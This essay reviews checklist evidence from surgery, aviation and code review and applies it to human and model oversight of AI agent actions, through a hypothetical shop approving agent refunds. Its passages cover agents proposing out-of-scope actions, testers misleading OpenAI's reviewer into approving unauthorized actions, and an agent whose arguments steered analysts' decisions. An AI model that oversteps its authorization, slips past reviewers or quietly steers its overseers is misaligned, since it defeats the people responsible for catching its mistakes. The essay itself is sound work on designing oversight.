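Haynes and colleagues tried the list in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals that adopted checklists in response to a government plan to publish how often each hospital used one. They compared about 109,000 operations in three months before adoption with about 106,000 in three months after. O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, made a similar comparison for children in 116 hospitals, using one year before adoption and one year after.

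| Study | Complications before | Complications after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues (adjusted) | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| O'Leary and colleagues | 4.08% | 4.12% | 1 child | None |

Neither change in the study by Urbach and colleagues was statistically significant, but a small benefit is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The observed drop, if real, amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The interval does rule out a reduction close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

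One possible explanation is that the eight hospitals were improving anyway, since a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem. But a later study of about 20,000 patients at one of the eight, Auckland City Hospital, found that outcomes there had been improving since 2004, years before the checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths within 90 days were 4% before the checklist and 3% after, which was not a significant difference.

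The 2009 study's results for individual hospitals are also puzzling. At one, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication, which the researchers couldn't measure, might explain the drop, but so might something unrelated to the checklist. At another hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% while the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%. It's much easier to believe that the checklist caused that improvement.

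Ontario's patients also had less to gain. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a US government summary of the dispute, points out that their risks before checklists were similar to those that earlier studies had reached after introducing them. About 61% of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. Only one child died in nearly 29,000 operations on children. Lower starting risk can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ontario's emergency patients had a 4.5% risk of death beforehand, and their risk didn't fall significantly either.

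Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued in an editorial that three months was too short for an effect to appear, according to MDedge's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. But the study of children covered a year, and Haynes and colleagues started collecting their favourable results in the first week of use.

Leape also recommended training and adapting the list to local conditions. Ontario didn't ignore training, since 97 of the 101 hospitals had an educational programme or some other special effort, but it didn't require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues note that most other studies with large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks. One American study in the review by Qaiser and colleagues shows why this matters. Complications were 23.6% among earlier patients, 15.9% when teams had training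 but no checklist, and 8.2% when they had both. Training alone came with half of the improvement. (The last figure represents only about six of 73 patients, so the split is very uncertain.)

The strongest evidence that the checklist itself can help comes from *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015). Two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties, one specialty at a time, in random order. If something else had improved care across a hospital, the specialties still waiting for the checklist should have improved too. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team completed all three parts. Across all operations after the checklist was introduced, including those where teams skipped some or all of it, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points. The second figure is fairer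 because teams may be most likely to skip a checklist when an operation is already going badly.

Five specialties are too few for random order to balance all the differences between patients. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the cases before the checklist and 55% of those with it. The reduction in complications remained after adjustment for this and other differences, but the overall fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, was not statistically significant.

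Recent reviews mostly favour the checklist, but they add less certainty than their numbers might lead readers to expect. Qaiser and colleagues report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies, but the 12 apparently include Ontario, where the fall was small enough to be due to chance. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three meta-analyses. All three associated the checklist with fewer complications and deaths, but González Mariño rated the overall confidence in their results "critically low". All three had flaws in how they combined results and assessed publication bias (the tendency of favourable studies to be published more often), and each had further flaws of its own. A separate weakness is that most of the underlying studies were observational. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covered 300 studies and found clearer benefits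 for outcomes such as communication than for complications and deaths. Only 38% of those studies described how teams had completed the checklist.

### What people record and what they do

Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, but Leape thought the likely reason for the disappointing results was that it "was not actually used".

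Nobody filmed the Ontario operations, but *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared records with video for 45 gynaecological operations at a hospital in Copenhagen. The hospital had expanded the checklist to 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer.

| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items said aloud on video |
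|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first cut | 95% | 47% |
| Before leaving the room | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

Møller and colleagues counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff may have checked some items silently, so they probably missed fewer than the study recorded. But the rest of the team learns nothing from a silent check, and informing them is half the purpose of the list. The pause before the first cut had eight items and typically lasted about 40 seconds. In nine operations, the team skipped the final check altogether.

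Colorado hospitals reported that the surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but when Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent trained observers to ten of them, they found that teams often did not follow it fully (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). At one Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

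The Dutch study also found that the odds of death fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole list. Urbach and colleagues doubt that the checklist explains much of this difference. A team might skip items in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway. The shop would make the same mistake if it compared requests with complete forms to requests with incomplete ones.

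Counting completed forms also wouldn't show whether clerks do the checks. The shop could instead use its planted requests to test individual answers. If a planted refund goes to a stranger's card and the clerk ticks "yes" to question 4, she missed the problem, even if she refused the refund for another reason.

### Emergencies and cockpits

Checklists have a clearer benefit when people have to remember an unfamiliar procedure. In a 2013 simulation trial, Arriaga and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams manage 106 staged emergencies, such as severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

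This is a large effect from a randomised experiment, but the outcome measure favoured the checklists because they listed the steps the researchers were counting. The trial couldn't show how many real patients would survive. For the shop, the result is most relevant to rare and complicated requests, such as closing an account after suspected fraud. A clerk who handles hundreds of refunds a week already knows the steps for an ordinary refund and is more likely to stop paying attention than to forget them.

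Airlines have used checklists for much longer than hospitals. *Cockpit Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1993) describes two ways to use them. Pilots can read each item and then do it, or they can set up the cockpit from memory and then have one pilot read out each item while the other checks it and answers. The second way gives the crew another chance to catch a mistake, as long as the pilot who answers really looks.

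Pilots can easily see what they expect to see, so Degani and Wiener recommended that they answer checklist items with the actual setting, such as the angle of the wing flaps, instead of "set" or "checked". They also advised putting the most critical items near the beginning and dividing long lists into shorter groups. They based this advice on watching crews, talking to pilots and studying accidents, and didn't test it in a randomised comparison.

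### Checklists for reviewing code

Code review is more like approving an agent's actions than surgery or flying is, because one programmer proposes a change and another reads it and decides whether it is safe to accept.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe method of encryption. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told a second to look for security problems. A third group also received a general security checklist, and a fourth received a shorter one tailored to the change and its flaws. The software warned people in the checklist groups if they had left any items unanswered.

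Reviewers told to look for security problems were about eight times as likely to find the flaws as those given no special instructions. Neither checklist significantly improved on that instruction, even though the short one pointed to the kinds of flaw present. With fewer than 40 people per group on average, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the checklists. The result is still an important warning for the shop, because a one-sentence instruction achieved most of the improvement a manager might hope to get from a form.

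One possible reason is that a reviewer can learn from a question where to look but still lack the knowledge to recognise a problem. Someone who doesn't know that an encryption method is unsafe can read "Is the encryption secure?" and tick "yes". The clerk's questions about amounts and cards need less expertise, so a form might help her more. The participants in the experiment also reviewed only a single change, so they had less need of reminders than she does. If she is told on Monday to "watch for refunds to the wrong card", she may have forgotten by her 900th request, but a form would put the question in front of her each time.

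The experiment also suggests that the three-group test of approval criteria proposed earlier needs a fourth group, which decides freely after reading one sentence about what to look for. Without that group, researchers would attribute to the form any improvement that the sentence alone could have produced.

Older studies of code reading have mixed results on checklists. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) compared students who used a checklist with students who read in their own way. According to Braz and colleagues, it found no significant difference in efficiency. In another student experiment, a checklist helped readers find more problems and halved the number of false alarms.

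A checklist's format may matter more than whether there is one. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, describes an experiment in which 70 people reviewed code with a plain checklist, a guided one that told them what to check, where and when, or no checklist. The guided list helped inexperienced reviewers find more errors in simple code. It didn't help with complex code, because it restricted how people worked. Reviewers who could find their own way through complex code with a plain list did better.

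### Setting up the shop's form

The code-review results suggest guiding new clerks through ordinary refunds one question at a time, and showing everyone the whole list when a request is complicated. The refund rule takes the answers in a fixed order, but the clerk can collect the facts in any order because the software can apply the rule afterwards. The evidence is experimental, but it comes from one study of programmers.

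The Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* draws on practice to advise that checklists be short, extremely simple and tested in real use. The Copenhagen teams spoke fewer than half of the 28 items on their checklist, but nobody tested whether they would have done better with 19. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, the shorter list didn't significantly outperform the longer one. The shop's best reason for keeping the form short is that every question takes time on 1,000 requests a week.

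Surgical teams most often neglect the final check, which comes when the work feels finished. *Enhancing Surgical Safety*, an audit from Sri Lanka, found that teams completed it at the right time in about 14% of operations, and cites figures of 0% from Australia and 22% from Switzerland. These figures are observational, and no experiment moved the same questions to a different time. The shop has a stronger reason to ask all its questions while the software is still holding the refund, because a "no" after the payment can't stop it. Software should handle any later checks, such as whether the bank accepted the payment.

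In the Copenhagen operations, a surgeon usually read out the items before the first cut, while a nurse was responsible for ticking them. A tick could therefore mean that the surgeon had read the item, or only that the operation was about to start. The shop's clerk works alone, so the software has to take the place of the pilot who reads the items. It can show her a question that she must answer with a fact, as Degani and Wiener recommended for pilots. For question 4, she might have to type the cardholder's name from the payment record before she can answer "yes". An account closure might justify a second employee, who reads the questions while the clerk looks up the answers. Both ideas come from aviation practice, and the surgical and code-review experiments didn't test them.

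*Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Sendlhofer, Mosbacher and colleagues, 2015) describes how a hospital in Graz, Austria, observed 305 operations in one pilot unit, over two test runs, before introducing the checklist everywhere. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study also adapted the list to their own routines. These are examples of good practice, but neither study compared hospitals that ran a trial with hospitals that didn't.

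The shop can learn more from its trial by copying the Norwegian design. If it has three clerks, it can draw lots to decide who starts using the form first and have the others follow at intervals of a few weeks, with planted requests in everyone's queue throughout. A general change, such as a busy season, would then affect clerks with and without the form. At 15 planted requests a week, the trial would need at least 11 weeks to detect even a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

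A question that never changes a decision wastes time, but it is hard to tell which questions to remove because a useful one can also go months without changing a decision. Suppose one harmful request in 50 fails a particular question and passes all the others. With five harmful requests a week, that question would prevent one loss every ten weeks, and the clerk would answer it about 10,000 times in between. At $2,000 per loss, it saves $200 a week. If her time costs $24 an hour, the question pays for itself as long as she answers it in less than 30 seconds, before counting any refunds she wrongly refuses because of it.

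The manager therefore shouldn't drop a question just because every answer last month was "yes". A better test is to plant requests that fail only that question and see whether clerks catch them without it. If they do, or if software can answer the question from the shop's records, the question can come off the clerk's form. This advice rests on arithmetic and judgment, because none of the surgical studies removed items one at a time. If software takes over a question, it should still check every request, including the 10,000 on which it finds nothing.

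## Keeping reviewers attentive when requests are many

A clerk who has to check thousands of harmless requests for every one she needs to stop will probably become less careful long before that one arrives. This problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the early 2010s that found few people paid attention to the permissions apps requested at installation, and many accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and oversee the agent at the same time. The shop's clerk only has to review requests, but she gets 1,000 a week.

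### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic measured how well people review commands in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited and paid for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment where nothing dangerous could run. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

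They refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

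The second row shows that the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed. If the testers had served as a backup to the model, the two together would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the model alone.

Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, and it fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which a third of practitioners said they had become less careful over time. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

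The earlier cost table used these two rates: at 13.6% the shop's review barely pays for itself, and at 5% it loses money.

### Whether the model or its criteria made the difference

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because a deleted file in a test environment harms nobody. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

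A more serious problem is that the testers apparently had no criteria. Anthropic's account mentions no checklist or written rules for them, and a list of dangers to watch for would have given away the purpose of the study. The model reviewer had a detailed list of actions to block. It also couldn't get tired, while the testers might have been tired or bored. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

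Criteria might explain much of it. In the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, a single instruction to look for security problems made people about eight times as likely to find the flaws. Anthropic could test this by giving half the testers a short list of what to refuse. It would also need to report false refusals, which it doesn't do for its own experiment.

Another experiment, with models as reviewers, does separate the effect of the criteria from that of the reviewer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded the actions that three coding agents proposed during tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files. They had each product's model reviewer judge the same actions twice, first with the user's original request and then with an added statement of what the agent could change.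 In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the added statement limited the deletion to the user's own.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the added statement | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With the added statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
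| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which wouldn't happen if the reviewers had merely become stricter. (The drop in Codex's false refusals could be due to chance.)

Replacing the reviewers with stronger models helped much less. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger model approved slightly more out-of-scope actions than the usual one. In Claude Code it approved far fewer, but only because it declined to give verdicts, and the software blocks any action without one. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false refusals rose from 23 to 134.

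Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of the agent's earlier commands, and even a very capable reviewer can't reliably apply an unstated rule.

These results probably overstate the benefit to an ordinary user. Yang and colleagues derived the added statements from the answer key they used to mark the decisions, so the statements covered exactly what the reviewers needed to know. A user writing their own would forget something. Still, the experiment shows that criteria alone can greatly change a reviewer's performance. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with people approving agents' actions, so Anthropic's result isn't good evidence that a model would outperform a person with a good checklist.

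### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them are clicking through by reflex. They may be, but the approval rate can't establish it. Consider four reviewers who each see the shop's 1,000 weekly requests, of which 5 are harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
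|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches every harmful request but is overcautious | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 requests but misses every harmful one | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches everything and the other catches nothing. The perfect reviewer approves more requests than either. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's model reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees, but a high approval rate alone doesn't mean it is careless.

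Anthropic gave the figure as 93% five months before it reported 97%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad proposals, or the mix of prompts may have changed. The planted commands are much better evidence of carelessness because the right answer to each was known.

### How users weaken the gate

Many users stop some of the prompts from appearing. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow any command starting with a word such as "python", though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. The second kind of rule removes almost as much protection as the first, because "python" can run any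 program written in that language.

Anthropic adds that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still saw.

Trębacz and colleagues found that users inside OpenAI did much the same. A sizable minority allowed every command starting with "python", and one person had a rule that always let the agent start another copy of Codex with its protections switched off. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of file damage, 80 of which involved actions that the user had set to run automatically. Some of these users faced hundreds of prompts in a session and accepted the risk to avoid answering them.

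An organisation that adds prompts to become safer may end up with fewer actions under review. Claude Code now suspends the broadest "allow" rules while its model reviewer is on, and restores them when the user leaves that mode. The shop should let only the manager write "allow" rules, and remove any "don't ask again" button from the clerks' screens. A clerk may be right that a request doesn't need her, but the manager should decide that from the shop's records.

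### Asking less often

A reviewer can catch more harmful actions when sent fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. If the person's attention runs out, the second system can have the worse outcome. This result comes from a model of how reviewers tire, not from an experiment with people, so its value depends on how realistic the model is.

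The shop can work out how much its clerk's attention would have to improve. Suppose the manager can pick out the 100 riskiest requests each week, and they include four of the five harmful ones. Let d₁ be the clerk's catch rate on those 100 and d₂ her catch rate when she reviews all 1,000. The shorter list catches more if

4·d₁ > 5·d₂

or if d₁ is more than 1.25 times d₂. If she caught 13.6% on the long list, as the testers did, she would need to catch only 17% on the short one. At 60%, she would stop 2.4 harmful requests a week instead of about 0.7. The comparison gets worse for the short list if the manager is bad at picking. If it contained only one harmful request, she couldn't stop more than one a week, however carefully she read.

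According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Many practitioners already pay closer attention to riskier requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 21% said they approved by default, but 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges.

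### Approving plans instead of single actions

Another way to ask less often is to request approval for a whole plan. Claude Code can present a plan before it changes anything, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

This suggests that people do engage when a question is about something they care about and understand. But a user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily noticed a danger. In Claude Code, the option to reject a plan is called "No, keep planning", and it lets the user tell the agent what to change. A user might choose it because they prefer a different design.

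People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. To find out whether plans improve safety, someone would have to plant dangerous steps in them, as Anthropic did with single commands.

Reviewing whole plans should help somewhat. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A plan shows its steps together, so a clerk could see the total of several refunds as well as each amount.

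Suppose the manufacturer recalls the coffee machine, and the agent plans to refund 40 customers. The clerk could check the list of orders and approve one rule: each customer gets back what they paid, on the original card, once. The software would then hold any refund that breaks the rule. Checking the 40 refunds separately would cost $40 at $1 a review, the same as 100 minutes of the clerk's time at $24 an hour. She should spend a fair amount of that time on the plan, because a mistake in it could affect all 40 customers.

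Plans also give the agent more room to persuade. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, the agent favoured one of two reasonable options, chosen by coin flip without the analysts' knowledge. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked later to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

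Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the analysts might have resisted a dangerous suggestion. But the trial shows that a person can approve a plan and feel responsible for it even after leaving most of the choices to the agent. The clerk should therefore decide what an acceptable recall plan must contain before she reads the agent's argument for its own plan.

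### Rare dangers and planted requests

A rested reviewer can also miss things because they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report a target.

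The effect may not be the same size for refund requests, because reading a request is different from searching a picture. The two approval experiments point in the same direction, although they also differed in many other ways. In Yan's simulated day, more than a third of actions were overreach, and participants blocked about 60% of those. Anthropic's testers saw one planted danger in a whole session and refused it 13.6% of the time.

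To keep baggage screeners attentive, airports use software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. After the screener answers, the software reveals that the weapon wasn't real. Screeners therefore see threats more often and learn at once whether they missed one.

The shop could do the same with planted test requests, which it already needs for measuring its catch rate. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting them is feasible, but each tester got only one, and the experiment didn't examine whether people became more careful afterwards. No published study appears to have tested whether repeated planted requests reduce inattention when people approve agent actions.

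With the 15 planted requests a week suggested earlier, only about 2% of requests would look dangerous. Raising that to 10% would take about 106 planted requests a week, which would cost $106 in review time. Each percentage point this added to the clerk's catch rate would save $100 a week, so an improvement of just over one point would cover the cost.

But the planted requests might only make her more likely to refuse. Each extra percentage point of false refusals affects about ten customers a week. If each false refusal costs $200, that is $2,000 a week, enough to cancel a 20-point improvement in her catch rate. If the shop only asks for a photograph, each costs $10, and the extra point cancels a one-point improvement. The shop should therefore make refusals cheap before it tries planting requests.

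### Handing the criteria to a model

A model reviewer can apply the same written criteria to the thousandth request as to the first. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for its own model reviewer, which works in two stages. The first is a quick filter instructed to block when in doubt, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flags.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases of overreach, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's default model, and the current version may do better.

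The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreach but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Which version is better depends on the cost of a false refusal. If both performed the same way on the shop's requests, their mistakes would cost this much each week:

| | At $200 per false refusal | At $10 per false refusal |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | $17,600 | $1,500 |
| Both stages | $2,500 | $1,700 |

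The rates come from programming, so the dollar figures are only an illustration. They do show that the shop shouldn't adopt a model reviewer's default strictness without considering what its own mistakes cost.

OpenAI's figures mainly describe how much work its model reviewer saves users. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. In what Trębacz and colleagues call an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those, and the other 3 went back to the user. Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

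These numbers don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or whether the 7 refusals were right. In separate tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

Evidence from real sessions also favours model review, though less firmly than the experiment does. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the model reviewer. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

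Outside tests have produced much worse results on harder cases. In tests by Yang and colleagues, before they added any statements, the three products' reviewers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions, far above Anthropic's 0.4%. Those tasks deliberately used vague requests, whereas most of an employee's ordinary actions are easy to classify. Miss rates and false refusal rates apply only to the kind of request on which they were measured.

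Some reviews fail because the reviewer doesn't know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested Claude Code's automatic review with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so their figures don't describe the version Anthropic ships. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks in one test set and 62.7% in another, where the text of a command didn't reveal the danger. With the same model in a system that first ran each command in an isolated copy and reported its effects, harm fell to 10.0% and 6.9%, respectively.

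Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to offer certainty, and they report that OpenAI's own testers sometimes misled the company's reviewer into approving actions the user hadn't authorized. Anthropic says in its documentation that automatic review "does not guarantee safety".

### Dividing the work

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business and its customers depend on. In its March post, it says that switching to the model reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

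Some of Anthropic's customers require human review at similar points. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's code reviews before they go out. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so their practices illustrate what cautious users do but don't establish what works best.

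For the shop, the evidence supports something like this:

| Work | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing fixed limits, such as never refunding more than the customer paid | Ordinary software | The answer is exact |
| Deciding what the agent may do in a task, such as which orders a recall covers | A person, before the agent starts | A model reviewer often misses limits that nobody has stated |
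| Screening large numbers of routine requests where a mistake costs little | A model reviewer with written criteria | It applies them at any volume |
| Approving account closures, refunds to a different card and promises of compensation | A clerk with the eight questions | A mistake could be serious, and she can look for facts outside the request |

The clerk would also see requests that the model reviewer refuses or can't decide, and a random sample of those it approves. The sample would show the manager whether the model was misreading ordinary requests, but it would be a poor way to find rare fraud. If one approved request in 1,000 were fraudulent, checking 50 a week would find about one case every 20 weeks. The manager could plant requests to measure what the model misses.

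The shop should keep the clerk's list short enough for her to investigate each case. In Claude Code, a user can write "ask" rules that send chosen actions to a person while the model reviews the rest. The shop's software could do the same for account closures, so that the clerk sees every closure, even those the model would have approved.
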